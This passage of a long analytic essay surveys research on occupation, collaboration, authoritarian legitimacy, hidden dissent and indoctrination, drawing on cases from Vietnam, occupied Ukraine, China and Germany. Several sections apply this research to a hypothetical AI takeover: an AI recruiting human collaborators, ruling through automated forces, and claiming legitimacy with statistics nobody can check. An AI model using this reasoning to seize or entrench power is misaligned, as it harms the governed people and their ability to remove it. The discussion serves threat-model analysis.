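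This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, though it applies most directly to hamlets near a cut-off. It can't show what happens when an army bombs far more heavily, which is when Zhukov expects violence to start working. Dell and Querubin also compared areas under the US Army, which relied on overwhelming firepower, with neighbouring areas under the Marines, who put more effort into winning over villagers. Guerrilla attacks seem to have been more common in the Army's areas. This comparison is weaker evidence because the areas may have differed in other ways.

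Damage to local government may harm a ruler who relies on collaborators as much as guerrilla attacks do. A village chief can't easily persuade people that the government protects them if its ally has just bombed their homes.

### Russian-occupied Ukraine

Russia has governed the parts of Ukraine it seized after February 2022 through both local collaborators and its own officials. In September 2022 it declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia, so it has not offered the promise of withdrawal that Edelstein thinks makes occupation tolerable. It has tried to make the residents Russian citizens.

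The occupiers began by screening people, a process known as filtration. At checkpoints and special centres, they questioned civilians, searched their phones and took their fingerprints. They detained people they suspected of having links to the Ukrainian army or pro-Ukrainian views. The screening gave them some of the information about individuals that new rulers usually lack, although a patriotic message on a phone is poor evidence that its owner is dangerous.

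Russian forces also removed officials who wouldn't cooperate. In March 2022 they abducted the mayor of Melitopol, Ivan Fedorov, and replaced him with a local councillor, Halyna Danylchenko. They released Fedorov within a week in exchange for nine captured Russian soldiers. They put Volodymyr Saldo, a former mayor of Kherson city, in charge of the Kherson region. They also brought in administrators from Russia.

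The UN human rights office reported in March 2024 that the occupation authorities had created a climate of fear through detention, torture and enforced disappearance. The authorities encouraged residents to inform on one another, and people came to fear even their friends and neighbours. People who refused Russian passports had trouble getting health care, social benefits and permission to move around.

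A Russian decree of April 2023 made people who refused a Russian passport liable to deportation from July 2024. Another, in March 2025, ordered Ukrainians without Russian documents to legalise their status or leave by 10 September 2025. Russia's interior minister claimed in 2025 that about 3.5 million people in the four regions had received passports. Accepting a passport is weak evidence of loyalty if a person needs one to see a doctor.

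Russia has put particular effort into schools. It imposed its own curriculum from September 2022, including its version of Ukrainian history, and brought in Russian teachers to replace local ones who refused to teach it. Human Rights Watch reported in *Education under Occupation* (2024) that officials had threatened parents with fines, detention or the loss of their children if the children studied the Ukrainian curriculum online. In 2025 the Russian education ministry moved to drop Ukrainian language lessons.

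Teachers have faced threats from both governments. A Ukrainian law of March 2022 makes it a crime to implement the Russian curriculum, and Ukraine has opened thousands of collaboration cases. The UN human rights office has criticised the law as too broad because it can punish people who merely kept essential services running. Attackers have killed several occupation officials with bombs and guns. These dangers raise what Marcum would call the cost of compliance, and probably help explain why Russia needed to bring in outsiders.

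UN investigators could not enter the occupied areas and relied heavily on interviews, many of them with people who had left. People who left may be more hostile to Russia than those who stayed. But Russia's own decrees confirm the pressure to take passports, and its officials have openly described the changes to schools.

### An occupier that needs no collaborators

AI could do much of the work that collaborators do. Software can already translate, so an occupier needs fewer bilingual locals. More capable systems could read seized tax files, assign rations and run a railway. Such systems would have badly weakened the 1923 Ruhr strike, unless the strikers had destroyed the equipment first.

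Automated forces would also ease Edelstein's dilemma on the occupier's side. Voters turn against occupations partly because soldiers die and the cost is high. If machines patrolled cheaply, an occupier could afford to stay for decades. The nationalist reaction would remain, because it comes from the people under occupation.

If Ferwerda and Miller are right about co-optation, a faction that shares power has less reason to resist, and a ruler who governed without local partners would lose that benefit. Even a ruler whose machines did everything might therefore appoint someone like Pétain, with real powers over matters the ruler didn't care about. Hitler's treatment of Europe's fascists suggests that an appointee with no authority might persuade nobody.

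AI would not automatically solve the problem that Dell and Querubin studied. In the American system in Vietnam, a computer already turned answers about thousands of hamlets into grades, which planners used to decide where to bomb. Faster software would not have helped if the bombs still fell on civilians. An occupier would need to know much more about individuals and be willing to use that knowledge to spare bystanders.

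After a worldwide AI takeover, most of the conditions that helped in Germany and Japan would be missing. People would have no foreign enemy to fear unless rival AI systems were still fighting, and few would believe that the new rulers intended to leave. A population devastated by the takeover might still accept help with food and medicine, but that would satisfy only the first of Edelstein's conditions.

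The AI systems might also need human collaborators until robots could run power stations and chip factories. The systems could offer collaborators money, protection or an advantage over their political rivals, much as human occupiers have done. Recruiting people would be harder if they expected humans to regain control and punish them, as Ukraine has punished collaborators in territory it has recaptured. That fear would largely disappear if they thought the takeover was permanent.

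## How rulers claim legitimacy, and why obedience hides dissent

On 10 July 1940, less than three weeks after the armistice, the French parliament voted by 569 to 80 to let Pétain write a new constitution. Prefects and other officials who carried out Vichy's orders could therefore tell themselves that they were obeying the law and were not traitors.

A ruler who convinces people he has a right to rule needs fewer police to make them obey. But if he keeps the police anyway, nobody can easily tell whether people obey out of conviction or fear.

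### Claims to a right to rule

In the early twentieth century, the sociologist Max Weber described three reasons people accept authority as legitimate. They may obey a king because their ancestors did, a prophet or war hero because he seems extraordinary, or an official because he holds his post under the law. Someone who has just seized power usually has trouble with all three, because he has broken with tradition and probably broken the law, and his personal appeal will die with him. Weber also noted that people often obey from habit, fear or self-interest, so obedience doesn't prove that they consider a ruler legitimate.

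For *Identity, procedures and performance*, von Soest and Grauvogel (2017) collected country experts' assessments of how autocrats claimed legitimacy in 98 states between 1991 and 2010. Closed regimes, which don't hold contested elections, relied mostly on a founding myth, an ideology or the leader's person. Regimes that did hold such elections stressed that they followed proper procedures, much as democracies do. Both kinds said they had made people richer and safer. Rulers also combine claims. According to *A Licence to Govern in the Post-Soviet States*, also by von Soest and Grauvogel, rulers in the former Soviet states present themselves as guardians of citizens' well-being while pointing to their election victories and appealing to nationalism. The experts assessed what rulers claimed, so their answers can't show whether anyone believed it.

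North Korea has one of the most durable founding myths. The Soviet army occupied the north and chose Kim Il-sung to lead it, but official histories credit his guerrillas with freeing the country from Japan in 1945. His son and then his grandson inherited both the story and control of the state.

An ideology can justify a ruler's power even after he has lost an election. The Bolsheviks won only about a quarter of the vote for Russia's Constituent Assembly in late 1917, and they dissolved it in January 1918 after a single sitting. Lenin argued that the soviets, councils of workers and soldiers, were a higher form of democracy than any parliament.

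Other rulers point to the disorder they have ended, even if they helped to cause it. Francisco Franco's revolt in 1936 began the Spanish Civil War, and in 1964 his government celebrated "25 years of peace". Park Chung-hee, who took power in South Korea in a coup in 1961, offered prosperity instead, and the economy grew very quickly under him. Even so, he won the 1971 election by only about eight points, and the next year he abolished direct presidential elections.

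A staged vote lets a ruler claim that the people chose him. Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, France's elected president, overthrew the constitution on 2 December 1851 and held a plebiscite less than three weeks later. His soldiers had just killed protesters in Paris, and voters could choose only yes or no. By the official count, about 7.4 million voted yes and 640,000 voted no. Hitler's government preferred to claim legal continuity. It never formally repealed the democratic constitution of 1919, and it presented its decrees as lawful under an act that parliament had passed in March 1933.

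Some of these claims are easier to discredit than others. A recession can undermine a ruler who promises prosperity, and evidence of fraud can undermine one who relies on elections. Later events can't disprove a claim based on what happened in 1945, although people can stop caring about it.

### Managed information instead of terror

Many recent autocrats have chosen the riskier claims. Guriev and Treisman (2019) argue in *Informational Autocrats* that such rulers survive mainly by convincing people that they are competent. In their model, the public can't see directly whether the ruler is competent, but a small, well-informed elite can. The ruler can censor these people, pay them to keep quiet, and broadcast propaganda, but all of this costs money he could have spent on living standards. Open violence would hurt him by spoiling his image as a capable leader.

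Guriev and Treisman used more than 950 sources to estimate political killings and imprisonment under leaders of non-democracies who first took power after 1945 and lasted at least five years. They also recorded which non-democracies had an official ideology.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders with more than 10 political killings a year | 62% (took power in the 1980s) | 28% (2000s) |
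| Leaders with more than 1,000 political prisoners in their peak year | 59% (1970s) | 16% (2000s) |
| Leaders with more than 100 political prisoners in their peak year | 88% (1970s) | 44% (2000s) |
| Leaders accused of torturing political prisoners | 96% (1980s) | 74% (2000s) |
| Leaders who first took office through an election | 14% (1970s) | 56% (2000s) |
| Non-democracies with an official ideology | 42% (1983) | about 20% (1990s and 2000s) |

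Human rights groups watch dictators more closely than they used to, so these figures may understate the fall in violence. The fall is steeper when Guriev and Treisman leave out rulers who faced a civil war or major insurgency, so the end of many civil wars doesn't explain it.

The newer autocrats also talk less about violence and more about the economy. Words related to violence made up 1.41% of the public speeches of seven overt dictators, including Stalin and Saddam Hussein, but only 0.51% of those of five informational autocrats. The informational autocrats talked about the economy more than twice as much. The speeches of Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew sounded almost like those of an International Monetary Fund official. Lee also criticised Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, for arresting an opposition leader under a security law instead of charging him with an ordinary crime.

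One objection is that many rulers still use open repression. Syria's Bashar al-Asad averaged nearly 1,500 political killings a year up to 2015, and Iran's government killed thousands of protesters in January 2026. Guriev and Treisman accept part of this objection, noting that Turkey detained tens of thousands of people after the failed coup of 2016. On the website for their book, *Spin Dictators*, they later named Asad and North Korea's Kim Jong-un as remaining "fear dictators". They describe China's Xi Jinping as a master of high-tech repression. In a 2022 interview with Review of Democracy, *Democracy Depends on Those Who Are Harder to Fool*, Treisman also said that Vladimir Putin had gone back to ruling by fear.

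Even rulers who fit the newer type use violence when it suits them, as Diplomatic Courier's *Trading Iron Fists for Instagram* points out about Paul Kagame's Rwanda. Talgatova (2024), in *Information Control in Autocracies*, recommends studying censorship, propaganda, surveillance and repression as parts of one system. The numbers show that a typical dictator today kills and imprisons fewer people than one did forty years ago, but this doesn't mean dictators have given up the ability to use violence.

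They are also a weak guide to rule after a takeover. Much of the change came from autocrats who won an election and then quietly dismantled democracy. A ruler who has just fought his way into the capital can't hide how he took power, and many of his subjects know someone his forces killed. He could still move towards managing information later, once fewer people remember the fighting.

### Why a hated government can look secure

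People sometimes hide what they really want because honesty is dangerous, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. They may cheer at rallies and vote for the only candidate while privately hating the government. Everyone else sees the cheering and concludes that opposition is hopeless. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses this to explain why a government that seems unshakeable can collapse after a trivial event.

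His explanation relies on thresholds, which Granovetter (1978) had used to explain riots. Joining a protest becomes safer as the crowd grows, because the police are less likely to catch any one person. Each person therefore has a threshold, the number of others who must already be protesting before he will join. Someone who hates the government but has children to protect may have a high threshold, and so may someone who likes the government.

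Suppose ten people have these thresholds:

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10

The first person protests whatever anyone else does. The next two will each join only if they see two people protesting. They see only one, so nobody joins and the lone protester looks like a crank.

Now suppose that the police insult the second person's brother, and her threshold falls from 2 to 1:

0, **1**, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10

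She joins the first protester. The third person now sees two people in the street and joins them. Three protesters are enough for the fourth person to join, and so on until nine people are protesting. Only the tenth stays at home, because he would need to see ten others.

The average threshold has fallen only from 4.7 to 4.6, a change that even a pollster who could measure it would barely notice. If the tenth person's threshold had instead dropped from 10 to 5, the average would have fallen five times as far, and the first person would still be protesting alone. The crowd stops growing when it reaches a gap in the sequence of thresholds, and nobody can see the gaps in advance.

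Kuran applied the theory to eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991). He argued that people there had hidden their opposition and so misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising. About 70,000 people marched in Leipzig on 9 October 1989, when many expected the security forces to shoot. The forces held back, and within two weeks the crowds had grown to roughly 300,000.

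The theory explains surprise well, but it is hard to test because researchers can't observe thresholds beforehand, and afterwards they can find a set that fits almost any sequence of events. Interviews with participants are of limited help, since people hide their past support for the old government once it has fallen. Those who joined late tend to describe themselves as long-standing opponents, according to *Now out of never*, a summary of Kuran's argument on the blog Utopia, You Are Standing in It!

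### The dictator's dilemma

A ruler sees the same cheering crowds as everyone else, so he may not know whether their support is sincere. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998), a chapter by the economist Ronald Wintrobe, gives the example of the Roman emperor Nero, who was very proud of his lyre playing. When Greek cities that held music contests began sending him every prize for the lyre, Nero concluded that only the Greeks knew how to listen to music.

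Wintrobe argued that the more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him, and the more reason he has to feel insecure. Nicolae Ceaușescu found this out on 21 December 1989, when officials assembled a crowd in Bucharest to hear him condemn unrest in the city of Timișoara. The crowd jeered, and the film of his speech shows his shock. He was executed four days later.

Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, point out that Wintrobe's conclusion doesn't follow automatically. The security forces that frighten people into silence can also stop a revolt. In their model, p is the chance that the ruler is popular, as people judge it before they see any crowds. A popular ruler always receives public support. An unpopular one receives it with probability q, which rises with repression because more people lie. After a show of support, the chance that he really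 is popular is:

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

The ruler then decides whether to mobilise his forces. Mobilising always stops a revolt. It is expensive, but less so for a regime that already has a large security apparatus. If he doesn't mobilise, opponents decide whether to revolt, and they succeed only if he is unpopular.

Suppose p is 40%, and opponents will rise if they think there is more than a 20% chance that he is unpopular. With invented values for the rest, the model gives these results after a show of support:

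| Repression | q | Chance he is popular | Share of power's value left after mobilising | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 87% | 10% | Opponents believe the crowds and stay at home |
| Moderate | 50% | 57% | 40% | He takes the gamble, opponents rise, and he falls if he is unpopular |
| High | 90% | 43% | 70% | He mobilises, perhaps for no reason |

In the model, the moderately repressive ruler is the one who risks losing power. A very repressive ruler knows even less about how much support he has, but he survives by treating everyone as a possible enemy. Partly free elections can help a moderately repressive ruler, because a win is informative enough to discourage opponents even if he cheats.

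Romania doesn't fit the model's assumption that mobilising always works, because Ceaușescu's army eventually refused to protect him. A ruler with an obedient automated force would come much closer to fitting it. He could stay in power without knowing what anyone thought of him, and he might also be able to find out through AI monitoring.

### Measuring hidden opposition

Researchers have used list experiments to try to measure how many people lie to pollsters. They randomly split respondents into two groups and show one group a list of, say, three politicians and the other the same list plus the ruler. Respondents say how many of the politicians they support, but not which ones. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share who support the ruler.

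In January 2015, Russians shown a list of three politicians said they supported 1.11 of them on average, while those whose list also included Putin said they supported 1.92. The difference implies that 81% supported Putin, compared with 86% who said so when interviewers asked directly. *Is Putin's popularity real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) concluded from this and similar surveys that his popularity was mostly genuine.

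The same researchers repeated the exercise between 2020 and 2022, and the results were more confusing. The gap had grown to around 20 points in most surveys, which could mean that many more Russians were hiding their opposition. But *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) also included placebo lists, with figures Russians had no obvious reason to lie about: the Cuban leader Fidel Castro, the long-dead Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and a Communist businessman, Pavel Grudinin.

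| Survey | Person | Direct question | List | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Putin | 86% | 81% | 5 |
| 2015 | Castro | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| March 2021 | Castro | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| June 2021 | Putin | 69% | 46–48% | 21–23 |
| June 2021 | Brezhnev | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| June 2021 | Grudinin | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| June 2022 | Putin | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| June 2022 | Castro | 54% | 40% | 14 |

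Few Russians can have been afraid to admit that they disliked Castro. Frye and colleagues think people undercount when a list gets longer, a fault known as artificial deflation. If so, most or all of the gap for Putin may come from the method. They think he was more likely than not about as popular as the polls suggested, but they can't rule out some lying. His approval in direct polls has stayed high since then. The Levada Center, a Russian pollster, recorded 85–87% in 2024, according to IStories (2024).

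In China, the gaps are larger. Erin Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick surveyed about 2,000 people online in June 2020 and another 2,000 that November. Hickel, in *Support for government in China*, compares their results with those of earlier list experiments. When asked directly in June, 94% said they supported Xi Jinping, but the list estimate was 65–70%. Support for China's system of government was 86% when people were asked directly and just over 50% in the list estimate. Of those who said they wouldn't protest, only 8% gave fear as the reason, yet the list estimates suggest that nearly 40% of all respondents stayed away from protests out of fear.

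Carter, Carter and Schick treat their figures for support as upper limits, because some respondents may have feared the government was watching them online and claimed to support it even on the lists. That is reasonable only if Chinese respondents don't undercount as Russians seem to, which would make support look too low. Online lists could also overstate support. Frye and colleagues mention a Russian study using internet samples in which the lists made Putin look too popular.

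Earlier estimates of support in China vary a lot. Hickel reports one list experiment that found support only 4 points lower than when people were asked directly, and others that put trust in national leaders or the central government between 62% and 77%. A substantial minority of Chinese people probably hide some opposition, but the exact share is uncertain.

List experiments have other weaknesses. Someone who supports nobody on the list has to answer "none", which reveals that he doesn't support the ruler. The estimates are also imprecise; the 63% for Putin in June 2022 could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 72%. And even a perfect list experiment would detect only lies. If people approve of a ruler because he has hidden his failures from them, as Guriev and Treisman describe, they will give the same answer in private.

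### Could an AI win acceptance by results?

An AI that ran an economy well could claim legitimacy from its performance, as nearly every authoritarian government does, and it might have better grounds for doing so. It would find it harder to appeal to shared ancestry or to a war of liberation fought beside its subjects, because it would have neither. It could still claim legal continuity by leaving a parliament or a human head of state in place, and if the takeover had been destructive, it could offer order.

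Many people would probably accept such a ruler if their incomes and health improved, but Park's narrow win in 1971 suggests that good results don't satisfy everyone. After ten years of rapid growth, about 45% of South Korean voters chose his main opponent, even though Park had the advantages of office.

Chile's plebiscites roughly show how apparent acceptance changes when people can refuse more safely. In 1980, Augusto Pinochet's military government held a plebiscite on a new constitution with no electoral register and reported that 67% had voted yes. In 1988, it asked voters to give Pinochet another eight years. This time there was a register, the opposition had television time, and opposition observers watched the count. Only 44% voted yes, although the economy was growing fast. Chileans had been through a deep recession between the votes and were answering a different question, so the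 drop doesn't measure how many had lied in 1980. The 1988 result is still much better evidence of what Chileans wanted.

In Gehlbach and colleagues' model, if everyone is too frightened to object, q is 100% and the chance that the ruler is popular stays at p, so an observer learns nothing from universal approval. This could happen even if the AI punished no one. People who had seen it take over by force might hide their objections even if it sincerely wanted to hear them.

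Even sincere approval wouldn't prove that people consented to an AI's rule. If the AI produced the economic statistics and no independent expert could check them, people might approve of results that didn't exist. Their approval would count as consent only if they could check what the AI told them and remove it from power if they disliked what they found. An AI that allowed this would give up much of what it had gained by the takeover.

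## Indoctrination through schools, media and camps

A ruler who frightens people into cheering still has to worry about what they think. Indoctrination is an attempt to change their beliefs so that they have no opposition left to hide. It differs from ordinary persuasion mainly in how little choice the audience has. Schoolchildren and prisoners, unlike newspaper readers, can't stop listening or switch to a rival source. They rarely hear anyone contradict the teacher, and may hear the same lesson for years. They also earn good marks, privileges or an earlier release by repeating it.

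The results of indoctrination are hard to measure, because the pressure used to teach people a doctrine also gives them a reason to pretend to believe it. The most useful studies look at people years after the pressure ended, or compare people who were under similar pressure but learned different lessons.

### Why rulers start with children

Frederick II of Prussia made primary schooling compulsory in the countryside in 1763, after peasant revolts in the 1740s and 1750s. He wanted village children to learn enough religion and morality not to steal or murder, but worried that if they learned too much, they would run off to the cities to become clerks. His school reformers argued that force alone would not make pupils obedient, and that children who believed obedience was right would go on obeying as adults, even when nobody was there to make them.

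Officials from Europe and the Americas later visited Prussia to study its schools. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan argues that many of their governments expanded primary schooling for the same reason, usually after a violent conflict frightened them. "Children are like sponges," she says in UC San Diego's *Education systems were first designed to suppress dissent*. Politicians expected children to learn obedience from both the lessons and the routine of sitting still and marching silently between rooms.

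Paglayan collected primary school enrolment figures for 40 European and Latin American countries between 1828 and 2015. Twelve of these countries had a civil war under a non-democratic regime, and their average enrolment rose from 20% of children aged 5 to 14 before the war to 32% within twenty years of its end. Enrolment was also growing in peaceful countries, but she estimates that after twenty years it had grown 11.2 percentage points more in countries that had a civil war. Banking crises had no such effect, which suggests that governments were responding to disorder rather than to crises in general.

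The motive is clearer in Chile, where rebels from the northern mining province of Atacama seriously threatened the central government in the civil war of 1859. Before the war, President Manuel Montt had told Congress that he was satisfied with the growth of primary schooling. A month after it ended, he blamed the disorder on the ignorance and bad morals of the masses and called a school system the most urgent task Congress could take up. Congress had failed to pass national school bills in 1843 and 1849, but it passed one in 1860.

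The government then opened new schools mainly in Atacama. It made little extra effort in the rebel provinces it had defeated easily, including Coquimbo, which also depended on mining. It doesn't seem to have been trying to please the rebels, since the new curriculum taught Catholic doctrine and they had wanted less Church influence over the state.

Paglayan's evidence is about what rulers hoped schools would do, and she doesn't claim that the schools succeeded. Countries that had civil wars may also have differed from peaceful ones in ways she couldn't measure. A review of her book in Education Next (2025) objects that most of her data come from Europe and Latin America, and that her American examples are selective. She quotes Thomas Jefferson on schools as guarantors of "peace and order" but omits his hope that they would also make citizens vigilant. This criticism is fair when her argument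 is applied to democracies, but it matters less for successor regimes, which rarely want vigilant citizens.

### New politics textbooks in China

Between 2004 and 2010, China's government introduced new politics textbooks for the last three years of high school, with the stated aim of giving students "a correct worldview". Provinces switched in different years, and only students who were just starting high school got the new books. Two students from the same province, a year apart in age, could therefore have used entirely different textbooks.

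Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, used this to measure what the books did. They surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University, who came from 29 provinces, and estimated:

attitude = province effect + year-group effect + β × N

N is 1 for a student who used the new textbooks and 0 for one who used the old ones. The province effect accounts for lasting differences between, say, Beijing and Yunnan, and the year-group effect for changes that affected all students of the same age. β is the effect of the new textbooks after both adjustments.

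Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more and thought bribery was less common. They considered China more democratic but were warier of unrestricted democracy and free markets. Most of these shifts were between 10% and 20% of a standard deviation. VoxEU's *Curriculum and ideology* reports a shift of about 25% of a standard deviation in views on whether China is democratic, compared with 10% for having parents in the Communist Party.

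Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates, meaning the share of students who adopted a view the government wanted them to hold because of the new books, out of those who would not otherwise have held it. The median rate across all the questions was 8%, at the top of the 3–8% range that an earlier study found for the effect of Fox News on American voters.

The government failed to change some of the attitudes it cared about. Students' sense of national identity and their views on ethnic minorities did not clearly change, and their support for protecting the environment fell slightly, if it changed at all. Students who had used the new books were less likely to have bought stocks or bonds, but they were about as politically active as other students. This last result isn't very informative, because students in China have few chances to be politically active.

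Cantoni and colleagues think it unlikely that the students were just repeating what they had learned for their exams, because the answers varied widely and 65% of students rated their trust in local government at 3 or lower out of 5. Trust in banks, charities and foreign investors did not rise, so the books had not just made students more trusting in general. But many Chinese people seem to hide their views from pollsters, so part of the shift may be in what students considered acceptable to say.

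Part of the effect may also have come from learning facts. The word "election" appeared twice in the old textbooks and 120 times in the new ones, and students who had used the new books were more likely to know that China elects village heads. A government can make itself look more democratic by selectively teaching true facts, which are harder for a sceptical student to reject than slogans.

### Germans who went to school under Hitler

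Nazi schools taught racial hatred across the whole curriculum, and membership of the Hitler Youth was compulsory. The organisation's official training handbook gave 45 of its 105 pages to racial ideology. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) looked for traces of this teaching in surveys from 1996 and 2006, by which time the former pupils had lived under other political systems for at least fifty years.

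The surveys covered about 5,300 people of German descent in 264 towns. Voigtländer and Voth classified respondents as committed antisemites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers, on a seven-point scale, to each of three questions about Jews, including whether Jews were partly responsible for their own persecution. About 4% of all respondents met this standard, compared with about 10% of those born in the 1930s. After adjusting for education and other characteristics, they estimated that being born in the 1930s raised the chance of meeting this standard by 5.8 percentage points.

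People born in the 1920s also held more hostile views than average, but the men among them were no more likely to be committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth think many of the most fanatical young men died in the war, often in Waffen-SS units with very high casualties.

The teaching had the most effect where people were already prejudiced. Parties that campaigned mainly against Jews had stood in German elections from the 1890s, and in a few districts they won more than 40% of the vote. If V is their average share of a town's vote between 1890 and 1912, in per cent, the estimated rise in committed antisemites among people born in the 1930s is:

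rise in percentage points = 4.3 + 0.40 × V

The rise is therefore 4.3 points in a town where these parties won no votes and 8.3 points in one where they averaged 10%. The slope is imprecise and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.72, but the formula still implies that the teaching had some effect in towns with no record of voting for such parties.

People born in the 1930s also lived through bombing, hunger and defeat as children, which might have affected their views. But those hardships don't easily explain why the rise in antisemitism was greatest where antisemitic parties had done well before 1914. Voigtländer and Voth attribute most of the rise to schools and youth groups, because the local number of radios, cinema seats and Nazi party members made no difference. Their inference is reasonable but indirect. Every German child went to a Nazi school, so nobody can compare towns with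 and without such schools.

### What East Germans kept from communism

East and West Germany reunited in 1990, after the East had spent about forty years under communist rule. In *Good-bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) compared what East and West Germans thought the state should do for its citizens. In 1997, East Germans were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than similar West Germans to say that the state should provide for groups such as the sick, the old and the unemployed. The gap was largest among older people, who had lived under communism longest. It had narrowed by 2002, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln predicted that it would take one to two generations to close.

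This now looks optimistic. When the same survey repeated its questions in 2017, the gap had narrowed further, but mostly because younger people had replaced older ones. Among people who answered in all three years, it had not clearly narrowed since 2002. If the overall gap kept closing at its 2002–2017 pace, East and West Germans would agree about support for the unemployed by around 2025, but would need another century to agree about support for the sick. On two of the five questions, people born in the 1990s to East German parents favoured state support more than those with West German parents did, although they had never lived under communism. Being born in the east made no clear difference, so they probably learned these views at home.

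It is hard to say how much of this was due to indoctrination. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* gives it as one possible reason, along with four decades of depending on the state. The gap also shrinks when researchers allow for higher unemployment in the east after 1990.

Whatever the cause, these views didn't protect the regime. On four of the five questions, even East Germans who had joined the protests of 1989 and 1990 favoured state support more than West Germans did. They wanted the old government gone even though they shared its view of what a state owes its citizens.

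### Radio and the uncensored internet

In a 2015 article, the economist Maja Adena and colleagues studied how radio affected the rise of the Nazis. Some German towns had much better reception than others because of hills and distance from transmitters, which had little to do with politics. Until 1933, the democratic government controlled political news on the radio, and the Nazi vote grew more slowly in towns with good reception. Hitler took control of broadcasting when he became chancellor that January. By the March election, good reception was helping the Nazis, and it later helped them recruit party members.

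Radio also led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities, most of all where antisemitism had long been common. Where it had been rare, the broadcasts made people with good reception less likely to denounce Jews.

Voigtländer and Voth found no lasting effect of radio, but they measured what people who had been children at the time believed half a century later, while Adena and colleagues measured what Germans did within a few years of the broadcasts. Radio may be good at getting people who are already hostile to act, and much worse than school at forming beliefs that last.

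Controlling the media also means keeping rival sources out. In an experiment published in 2019, Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free tools for getting past China's internet censorship and followed about 1,800 students for eighteen months. Nearly half of those who received the tools never used them, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

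Chen and Yang also paid some students small rewards for answering quizzes about articles on those sites. These students kept reading foreign news after the rewards stopped. They became better informed, trusted the Chinese government less and were more pessimistic about the economy. They passed some of what they learned on to their roommates, but too little for the news to spread widely without help.

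Censorship can therefore work even if it is easy to get around, as long as people see no reason to try. A system that relies on this indifference is vulnerable to anything that gives them a reason, such as a financial crash or an epidemic that officials are obviously lying about. The students weren't typical of China, but their lack of interest is striking because they had the skills to get around the censorship and were probably more curious about the outside world than most people.

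### Thought reform in Chinese prisons

The Chinese Communists had far more control over the people they put through thought reform after 1949. The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese who had been through it, mostly soon after they reached Hong Kong in the mid-1950s. He described the process in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961). One of the Westerners, whom he called Dr Charles Vincent, was a French physician who had practised in China for twenty years.

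In prison, the process began with an attack on the prisoner's identity. Interrogators told Vincent that he was a spy and that his medical work had been a cover. Between interrogations, his cellmates, who were further along in their own reform, shouted at him to confess. Guards chained him and kept him awake for days. Under this pressure, prisoners came to feel guilty, even if they didn't know of what, and they denounced friends and colleagues. Lifton thought these betrayals mattered because they cut prisoners off from their old lives. Many eventually feared they would die or go mad.

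Then the guards suddenly became kinder. They took the chains off the prisoners, let them sleep and suggested that they could save themselves by cooperating. After such misery, the prisoners were eager to confess and often invented crimes. The interrogators rejected the wildest stories and taught the prisoners to reinterpret real events as crimes, so that they came to describe an ordinary conversation about the news as passing intelligence.

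Prisoners then spent months or years in group study. For most of the day they discussed communist texts, criticised one another and found "bourgeois" motives in their own pasts. Those who made progress won better treatment and the group's approval. Prisoners then wrote a final confession and presented themselves as new men, after which foreigners usually left the country.

Chinese teachers and students more often went through a milder version at special colleges. It began with several weeks of friendliness and open discussion. Then the group turned on each member and demanded that he write a confession of his own faults and his family's.

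These methods were very effective at extracting confessions but produced few lasting converts. Many of the Westerners were confused when they reached Hong Kong, and some repeated communist arguments. When Lifton followed up several years later, most had rejected the doctrine, though some still felt guilty or anxious, and a few remained sympathetic to their captors. Studies of American prisoners in the Korean War found a similar pattern. Chinese captors put thousands of them through lectures and self-criticism, and many cooperated to some extent, but only 21 refused to go home.

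Lifton's evidence is much better for the Westerners than for the Chinese. China expelled the foreigners whether or not they had changed their minds, but the Chinese he met had chosen to flee, so he would have missed anyone who was truly converted by thought reform. Those who stayed in China also never got the kind of release that Lifton thought let people recover their old beliefs, since the same party still controlled their jobs, newspapers and study groups.

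### The camps in Xinjiang

From 2017, Chinese authorities detained Uyghurs, Kazakhs and members of other mostly Muslim groups in camps across the north-western region of Xinjiang. Outside estimates commonly put the number detained at around a million, though the government has never published a count. It first denied that the camps existed, then described them as voluntary vocational training centres that protected people from extremism.

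Leaked government documents contradict the claim that people were in the camps by choice. Under a 2017 operating manual, staff had to prevent escapes, double-lock the doors and keep detainees under constant video surveillance. The manual also set up a points system that scored detainees on ideological change, study and discipline, and linked the scores to rewards and punishments. A leaked list from Karakax county records why several hundred people were detained. The reasons included wearing a veil, applying for a passport and having too many children.

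Former detainees describe long hours of Mandarin lessons, patriotic songs and self-criticism, and pressure to give up religious practices. The UN human rights office reported in August 2022 that allegations of torture were credible and that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. It relied partly on interviews with 26 people who had been inside the camps, two-thirds of whom described torture or other ill-treatment. The group is small and unrepresentative, but leaked documents and satellite images of the sites support much of what they said.

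The government announced in December 2019 that all "trainees" had graduated. Some camps closed, but by then courts had sent many people to ordinary prisons, often for long terms, and officials had moved others into supervised factory jobs.

Nobody outside the government knows what the camps did to people's beliefs, because independent researchers can't survey Xinjiang. Lifton's findings suggest that few adults would have sincerely given up their religion. But the camps could change the culture without converting anyone, because parents who are afraid to pray or speak Uyghur at home pass on less of their religion and language to their children. Many of those children now attend Mandarin-language boarding schools.

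### When forced assimilation backfires

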